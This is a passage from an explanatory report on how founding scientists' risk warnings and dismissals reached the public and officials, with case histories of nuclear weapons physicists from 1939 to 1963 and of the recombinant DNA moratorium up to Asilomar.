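# How founding researchers' views on risk shape public opinion and policy

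## How a founder's opinion reaches the public and the government

A founding researcher is someone whose work underlies a field and whom outsiders treat as able to speak for it. Newspapers often call such a person a "pioneer" or "godfather". Since the 1930s, founders have warned of serious dangers from their own fields, including physicists on the atomic bomb, molecular biologists on spliced DNA and computer scientists on artificial intelligence. Other founders with equally good credentials have told the public not to worry. In this report, an alarm is a founder's public statement that the field's work carries a serious danger, and a dismissal is a founder's public statement that a feared danger is unreal, remote or manageable. The reception of either is what the public comes to believe and what officials do afterwards. Receptions have varied widely, with action following some alarms within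 months and others only after decades.

A founder's authority combines three things that people often confuse: knowledge of how the technology works, skill at forecasting its effects, and public standing, meaning the readiness of outsiders to listen. Founders have the knowledge almost by definition, because it comes from building the technology, and they usually have the standing too. Their forecasting skill is an open question in each case, since the effects depend on what armies, companies and ordinary users do, and laboratory work gives little practice at predicting that. Even knowledge does not guarantee confidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are less certain about it than committed users one step away, a pattern known as the certainty trough.

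Of the three, standing does most to get a founder heard.

### Why standing gathers on a few people

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for a piece of work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit," one physicist told Zuckerman. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. It appears mainly when scientists of unequal fame write a paper together or when several people independently make the same discovery. Because the bias favours the laureates, their accounts of it are more credible than accounts from the scientists it harms would be.

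Well-known researchers get more attention partly because scientists have too little time to read everything. In one study that Merton cites, each chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers therefore look for cues, and the author's name is an easy one to use. Among psychologists, it guided between 15% and 23% of choices about what to read. Readers get more from a famous author's paper because they read it carefully, which reinforces the habit of choosing papers by name. In a survey of American physicists, Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, holders of lesser awards 38, and physicists without awards 17. Some of that gap must reflect differences in the quality of their work.

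A cleaner test is to see whether a name changes the verdict on the same text, but Merton had only anecdotes. In one, a committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in *Nobel and novice*. They sent reviewers an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, with Smith's name on it, Inoua's, or neither. According to an account titled *Pandora's Box*, Smith had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42, and 821 of the 3,300 researchers invited agreed to review. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48% who saw no name, and 65% who saw Inoua's. A name probably counts for more with reporters and ministers, who usually cannot check the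 reasoning as these reviewers could, though the experiment did not test that.

Fame also goes to only some of the people who deserve it. The French Academy capped its membership at 40, which left out Descartes, Molière and Proust. Merton wrote that every system of honours has such people, who occupy "the 41st chair". The scientist whom the press treats as the founder of a field may have several equals whom nobody asks about its dangers.

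The advantage is only a tendency, and research on grants shows that it can grow or fade. One study described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* found that applicants just above a funding threshold later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. But in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, near-miss applicants averaged $0.29 million less than narrow winners from the US National Institutes of Health over the first five years, then closed that gap in the next five and went on to outperform them.

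Researchers can't remove a living scientist from a field to see how a star's standing affects everyone else in it, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used deaths instead in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for funding, citations, patents, prizes or academy membership. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found the articles closest to it in topic, by any author, and the economists treated each cluster as a small subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars had survived, matched on journal, year, number of authors, the star's age and citations.

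They then compared the change after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields, a method called difference-in-differences. Relative to those subfields, the star's co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers after the death, while scientists who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. By the fifth year the rise fully offset the fall. The rise was largest, about 38%, for articles in the top 1% by citations, and was not measurable in the bottom quarter. Most of the additional authors came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive.

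Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. The growth was about 13% in subfields whose star had an above-median citation count and about 4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the rest. The researchers caution that this comparison is a correlation. They also note that the newcomers moved effort from other topics and published no more in total, that the new papers did not necessarily contradict the old ones, and that other sciences may behave differently.

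The study measured papers, and opinions about risk may follow a different pattern, but it is still relevant to interpreting specialists' silence. When a founder warns of a risk or dismisses it and other specialists don't object, they may agree, or they may not want to challenge a famous colleague.

### From statement to decision

A founder's standing makes people willing to listen, but the opinion still has to reach someone who can act on it. There are six main routes, which differ in who chooses the audience and in what records they leave for historians.

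A private letter goes to one decision-maker and puts no public pressure on them. The writer needs access to that person, or a go-between who has it. The famous example is Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Archives keep dated letters, so historians can often trace what the recipient did next.

The government asks an advisory committee a question, and the scientists on it answer as a group. This makes each member's opinion less distinct but brings it to the people who draft decisions. The government can still ignore the answer, as President Harry Truman did in 1950 when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of a committee led by Robert Oppenheimer.

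Testimony is public, and legislators choose the witnesses. Each witness is one of many. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You counted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of the US Congress between 1960 and 2018, or about ten per hearing. People remember James Hansen's 1988 testimony on global warming to a Senate committee. Most academics are at a disadvantage because they tend to speak tentatively and get little or no preparation from their employers, while many private-sector witnesses have had coaching, according to Scientific American. In one survey the magazine cites, interest groups helped a third of witnesses write their statements.

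An open letter carries the combined reputation of everyone who signs it. Paul Berg and other molecular biologists used one in 1974 to ask colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. A founder can also reach the public alone through press interviews, as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did on leaving Google in 2023. Both methods influence officials largely through public attention, which affects officials less than it seems to. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how governments choose which problems to address, reports a study of social media and Congress by the political scientist Daniel Schiff. Congressional attention to AI followed public attention when the public discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics, even though legislators' own interest in AI ethics was growing.

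The last route starts with a politician who already holds a view and looks for a scientist who shares it. This is common. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, reports that congressional staff and the science fellows who work beside them used research most often to support established positions and less often to form new ones. *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, an account in the same magazine by someone who had worked in Congress, says that staff put party positions first, as expected, but ranked academic scientists surprisingly low. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki may have got his doubts about HIV from the virologist Peter Duesberg, or he may have found Duesberg because he already had doubts. Duesberg would have had much more influence in the first case, but a speech quoting him is consistent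 with both.

### The policy window

The same statement can have no effect one year and lead to a law the next. The usual explanation comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in US federal policymaking, mostly in health and transport.

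Kingdon distinguished three activities that run side by side, which he called streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. Action becomes possible during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another subject faster than specialists can devise a solution from scratch. They add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution already exists.

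A warning alone therefore supplies only one of the three ingredients. A founder who only describes a danger is what the political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls a "problem broker". One who also proposes a worked-out remedy, such as a licensing agency or a moratorium (an agreed halt to certain work until its risks have been assessed), is acting as what Kingdon called a "policy entrepreneur" and has a better chance of getting something adopted while the window is open. A founder who dismisses a danger has an easier task, needing only to keep officials from seeing a problem or give them a respectable reason to wait until the window shuts.

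A proposal that reaches the agenda can also still be far from becoming law. Signé describes later work that splits Kingdon's window into one for winning official attention and one for adoption, where the outcome depends on vetoes and party numbers. Accidents do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether the cause of the harm is clear, the public already cares, and organised groups are ready to use the moment.

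The framework's loosely defined terms are a weakness when it is used to judge founders. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they concede the criticism that researchers share its vocabulary but not its definitions. This looseness lets anyone infer from a law's passage that a policy window was open. That claim is informative only if it rests on evidence independent of the law's passage, such as a change of administration, a shift in the polls or a bill already in draft. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarising Kingdon, also lists signs that a window is closing, including a crisis passing, a key official leaving and no single proposal emerging.

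### Judging whether a statement changed anything

Timing comes first because it is easy to check. If officials had begun drafting before the founder spoke, the statement did not start the process, though it may have changed it or sped it up. Even if the founder spoke first, the order of events alone does little to prove that the statement influenced the policy.

Minutes, memoranda and successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of a founder's influence than public citations, because politicians often cite science to justify decisions they have already made. The strongest evidence is a private paper in which an official changes position and gives the founder's argument as the reason.

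The goal is to estimate a statement's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the statement. Azoulay's data show how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The number of papers in the dead stars' subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it declined faster in the matched subfields. Relative to the matched subfields, those that lost a star if anything gained, by an imprecisely estimated 5.2%. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the decline to the star's death.

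Researchers can't compare a letter to a president with 31,142 matched controls. They have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what happened in countries where no founder spoke, what officials were already planning, and whether somebody else was about to say the same thing. This last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. Merton noted that Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists to match those contributions. If warnings are like discoveries, many would have come from someone less famous had the founder kept quiet. The founder's contribution would then be to deliver the warning sooner and draw more attention to it, which can still matter a great deal when there is limited time to act.

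Other possible causes need the same scrutiny. Accidents, wars, elections and lobbying all change policy, and they often coincide with a founder's statement because they prompted it. Lobbying is unusually heavy in AI. Research that Signé reviews describes the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote problems, supply solutions and finance political support all at once. When a founder and a powerful industry both get the outcome they wanted, it is nearly impossible to isolate the founder's influence. The evidence of influence is much stronger when a founder prevails against well-funded lobbying.

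None of this shows whether the founder was right. Officials can pass a law against a danger that never existed or ignore a correct warning, and they can make the same mistakes with a founder's claim that a risk is small. Later events don't always settle the question, because a warning that leads to effective precautions prevents the disaster that would have confirmed it, and a founder who called a catastrophe possible isn't refuted when none occurs. The founder's accuracy therefore has to be judged separately, against both what people could have known at the time and what they learned later.

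Six questions apply to every case, for alarms and dismissals alike:

1. Who spoke, what did they know at first hand, and what did they stand to gain or lose by speaking?
2. What exactly did they claim, how confidently, and did they propose a remedy?
3. By which route did the statement reach the public and officials?
4. What did the public come to believe, and what did officials do?
5. How much of that would have happened anyway?
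6. Was the claim right, on the evidence of the time and on the evidence since?

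## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1963: physicists who warned, physicists who reassured

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933 not to expect power from it. The Times quoted him calling the splitting of atoms a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and saying that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, explains that he was discussing nuclei struck by protons from a new accelerator. He was right about that method, because the accelerator used far more energy than the reactions released. But his broader forecast failed. An extract from his 1939 biography, filed with *England 1933*, the recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard, reports that he told the meeting physicists were "not likely ever" to control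 atomic energy well enough for commerce, yet Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor nine years later.

The newspapers simplified Rutherford's remark. Two days after the speech, the Otago Daily Times's *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported, under the heading "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford privately expected a terrible weapon and played down the prospect to delay its development. That is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public if he had seen no danger.

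Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Berlin that spring, read the remark in London and thought of an answer to it while crossing a street. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He knew of no such element, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. The British physicists he told showed no enthusiasm, and he failed to raise £2,000 to test other elements. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw it. Weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin had split uranium. The physicists who ignored him before then had judged reasonably, since his alarm depended on a reaction nobody had seen.

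After the discovery of fission, Szilard and Fermi disagreed about how to treat an uncertain danger. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking Fermi, through Isidor Rabi, to keep the possibility of a chain reaction quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi called the possibility remote and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. In March 1939, both Szilard's and Fermi's experiments detected the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Szilard campaigned to withhold the results, but the effort failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own.

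### What Einstein's letter did

Two approaches to the US Navy failed. In July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to see Albert Einstein, hoping he would warn Belgium not to sell Congolese uranium to Germany. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction until they explained it, but he had more public standing than any other living scientist. Szilard, who knew the work first-hand, found when he asked a chemical company for graphite that his name meant little to outsiders. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it. The letter, dated 2 August, described extremely powerful bombs as conceivable.

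Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. The president's new Uranium Committee met on 21 October. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's approval, but when the army's representative asked how much money he needed, he said $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The officer objected that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case somebody might take another look at the army's budget, and the officer promised the $2,000.

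The money arrived the next spring. According to Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940. In June 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi because he feared a congressional inquiry if the government spent heavily on the advice of foreigners and the work failed. A $40,000 contract followed in November, after the engineer Vannevar Bush took over supervision.

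Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, disputes that Einstein's letter was vital to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. Wellerstein thinks that if nothing had changed after that, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. Time's claim that the project "was born" with Einstein's signature is therefore odd. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also has "no doubt" that the letter was vital.

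The push came from Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum on a "super-bomb" in March 1940. They estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of pure uranium-235 that would sustain an explosion, at about 600 grams (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). The modern figure is about 46 kilograms. They had overestimated how readily the nuclei split, which made a bomb look much easier to build than it was. They also warned that radiation would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the weapon. Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to a government adviser, who had a committee set up, codenamed MAUD. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee, but they served as consultants.

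In July 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its concrete plans and its authors' reputation in Washington. But when Oliphant flew to the United States in August to ask why nobody had responded, he found that Briggs had not acted on the reports, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt approved research but not production, and gave his written go-ahead on 19 January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

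There is a good case that Einstein's letter led to the committee and the first $6,000, but only a weak case that it led to the bomb. The best argument for giving it more credit is that it helped fund the graphite work that led to Fermi's reactor. The letter is famous partly because the government inserted copies into early printings of its official history of the project. Wellerstein suggests that a famous pacifist's endorsement helped officials justify the weapon.

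The letter was right that a bomb was possible, but Germany never came close to building one. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). He could not have known this in 1939. German scientists had discovered fission, and by 1940 much of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

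In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley to work out how a bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Another, Hans Bethe, soon found reasons to think this could not happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. For fusion to spread through the air, a heated region must gain energy from it faster than it loses energy to its surroundings. The faster electrons move in a hot gas, the more radiation they give off, and most of that radiation escapes. Even assuming that nitrogen fused about as readily as it conceivably could, the three physicists found that losses exceeded gains across the range of temperatures. They concluded that a self-sustaining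 reaction was unlikely, but called for further work because the experimental data were poor. The report appeared a year after the first nuclear test, so the people who approved that test had relied on earlier, rougher calculations. None of the more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then has ignited the air.

Physicists could work out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere from physics alone, without guessing what governments would do, and Edward Teller, who raised the alarm, helped to refute it. Calculations by the same community could still go badly wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. The ignition calculation was safer because its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic.

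### Why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition failed

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had for building the bomb. On 11 June, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished a secret report on what to do with it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on international control, and that without an agreement, an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first use. It also argued that even readers who thought agreement hopeless should want to wait, because every month of delay would lengthen the American lead.

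The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. It argued that secrecy would not help for long, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union was too large to have no uranium. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might take twenty. Spies sped up the Soviet work, so the report's forecast was partly lucky, but it was far more accurate than Groves's. The report was less convincing in doubting that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

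The proposal arrived too late. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, the group of senior officials who advised on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would save.

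The officials also consulted other founders. Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, formed the committee's scientific panel. In a short paper of 16 June, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed. Its members wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, but they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in these political and military questions. The Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the Franck proposals on international control.

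Szilard then circulated a petition opposing atomic attacks at least until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. It gathered 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee. Neither President Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Wartime secrecy made it a crime to go to the press, an option scientists usually have when they fail to persuade officials. The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, with parts censored.

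### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 revived Teller's older idea of a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse forms of hydrogen, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington in October to argue for an urgent programme. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, supported them, and Teller lobbied just as hard.

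The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. On 30 October 1949 all eight members present advised against it, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They also recommended making more ordinary atomic weapons.

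The members split over how absolute the refusal should be. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the country should never build a hydrogen bomb, because it might become a weapon of "genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the bomb. They argued that monitoring would probably reveal a test by any country that broke the pledge. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had signed the Franck Report, but this time he wrote with regret that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

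Three of the five commissioners also opposed a crash programme, while the military chiefs, McMahon and the commissioner Lewis Strauss supported one. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had assigned to study the question. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work within minutes. Teller and Lawrence had helped organise the pressure on him, but after the Soviet test he would probably have made the same decision without them.

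The committee did better than Teller on the technical questions. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that the design Teller had been promoting would not work. Ulam and Teller found a workable design in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate.

Teller was right about the Soviet Union. Its scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in 1949, tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and had a full two-stage design by November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of that work, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could still have waited without falling dangerously behind. The two judgements are compatible, because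 Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which nobody presented to the Soviet government, might have failed without doing the United States much harm.

In late 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in 1954 Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring the clearance, officially because of Oppenheimer's associations and defects of character. Other government scientists must have seen that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

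### Fallout and the test ban

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks. Linus Pauling, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on the chemical bond, became the best-known scientific critic of the tests. He launched a petition in May 1957 and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with signatures from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries. Teller was his chief opponent, and the two debated on television that February. Pauling had founded modern structural chemistry and Teller had helped invent thermonuclear weapons, but neither specialized in how small doses of radiation affect people.

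Much of their dispute was about how to describe the same risk. Teller compared the average person's dose with natural radiation and likened the danger to being an ounce overweight. Pauling multiplied the small individual risk by the population of the world. If fallout gave each person one chance in 100,000 of a fatal cancer, for example, no individual would notice the difference, but 30,000 of the world's 3 billion people would die. They also disagreed about whether harm stays proportional to dose at very low levels, as Pauling assumed, or disappears, as Teller thought it might.

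Teller also defended testing as a way to develop a "clean" hydrogen bomb, one with little fallout. Most of a hydrogen bomb's fallout comes from splitting uranium, much of it in a casing around the fusion fuel. Replacing that casing with lead reduces the fallout but also removes much of the explosive power. In June 1957 Teller, Lawrence and a colleague told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce weapons almost free of fallout, and Eisenhower repeated this in public. Their claim had a technical basis, since a 1956 test had drawn about 95% of its energy from fusion. But armed forces had little reason to give up explosive power, and most of the weapons they deployed were not clean. In late 1957 Eisenhower moved a science advisory committee into the White House, and through it he began to hear from physicists who disagreed with Teller. In August 1958 he offered to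 suspend tests, and a moratorium lasted from late that year until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Meanwhile, evidence about strontium-90 was accumulating. This fission product has a half-life of about 29 years. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in children's bones. Starting in 1958, a citizens' group and university scientists in St Louis collected some 300,000 baby teeth. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The teeth proved that children had been exposed, but could not show how much illness the exposure caused.

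Later estimates partly support both Teller and Pauling. The average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at around a twentieth of natural background, so Teller was right that it was small for most individuals. Radiation-protection agencies adopted Pauling's rule that harm is proportional to dose, although direct evidence at such low doses is still limited. US health agencies used the rule to estimate that fallout would cause roughly 11,000 additional cancer deaths among Americans alive during the testing years. Pauling's largest totals are less certain because they include harm from radioactive carbon over thousands of years. Both men paid too little attention to iodine-131, a short-lived fission product that also reaches children through milk and probably caused tens of thousands of thyroid cancers in the United States.

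In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pauling's petition had come after Nehru's appeal and the public anger over Castle Bravo, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both superpowers a stronger reason to negotiate. Pauling probably contributed by keeping the health argument in public view. President Kennedy used that argument when he presented the treaty on television, speaking of children with leukaemia. Teller testified against ratification, warning that the ban would hold back American defences, but the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. Strontium-90 in milk fell over the following years, while the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons.

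## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982: a halt called by the scientists themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. The usual method starts with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. Some of these enzymes leave short loose ends that stick to any other DNA with matching ends. A researcher can, for example, cut a gene out of a frog's DNA and cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The gene's ends stick to the plasmid's, another enzyme seals the joins, and the researcher puts the ring into a bacterium. Every time the bacterium divides, it copies the frog gene too. Biologists call the resulting population of identical cells a clone.

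Much of the worry came from the use of *Escherichia coli* as the usual host. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared that researchers would give *E. coli* a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumour virus, and that a worker would then carry the bacterium out of the laboratory in their body. Nobody knew how likely this was. Physicists had been able to calculate whether they might ignite the atmosphere, but biologists could not calculate this risk, and the obvious way to measure it was to do the experiments they feared.

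### From a student's project to a public letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and the instructor, a microbiologist named Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, during the controversy.

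Berg saw no real danger at first, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But he consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed putting the virus's genes into bacteria. Mertz gave up cloning altogether. In 1972 she and a colleague found that one restriction enzyme left sticky ends, which made joining DNA far easier, and she used it to make a hybrid that could in theory have multiplied in *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried this, she said she had sterilised the material instead. The following year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, who later held the patents, cloned antibiotic-resistance genes by a similar method.

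Berg also organised a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing cancer in humans. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the several million people who received them showed no change in cancer rates. Berg then had his staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. The virus had therefore already been escaping from its dishes, although nobody had fallen ill.

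Boyer described the cloning work that June at a conference in New Hampshire. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. Their letter appeared in the journal Science in September 1973 and attracted little notice outside the field. The following March Richard Roblin, a biologist preparing a lecture on ethics, wrote to ask the Academy what had become of the issue. By then the Academy had turned to Berg, on Singer's suggestion.

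Berg invited six colleagues to a one-day meeting in April 1974. They included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and David Baltimore, who won a Nobel Prize the next year. Another, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. The meeting led to a letter to Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which the Academy released at a press conference on 18 July. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter also urged caution in cloning animal DNA, asked the NIH director to set up a committee to write rules, and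 called for an international meeting. The 11 signatories said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The letter was mostly a statement against interest, meaning a claim that leaves the speaker with less money, standing or freedom to work. The signatories asked themselves to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field. Cohen and Boyer had more mixed motives. According to an account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen heard that Berg's group included no plasmid specialists and threatened to write his own letter, and Berg then asked him to sign. Cohen also filed an invention disclosure with Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the letter came out.

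Scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. France's research agency imposed similar limits on its grants that summer, Britain set up a working party, and on 7 October NIH created a committee. The 1974 letter clearly caused much of this, since it had requested the NIH committee. The worry came from Pollack, Mertz and the two young researchers in New Hampshire, not from the letter's famous signatories. The 1973 letter had raised the same danger with little effect. The 1974 letter had a specific request, a press conference and Watson's name, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

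### Asilomar, February 1975

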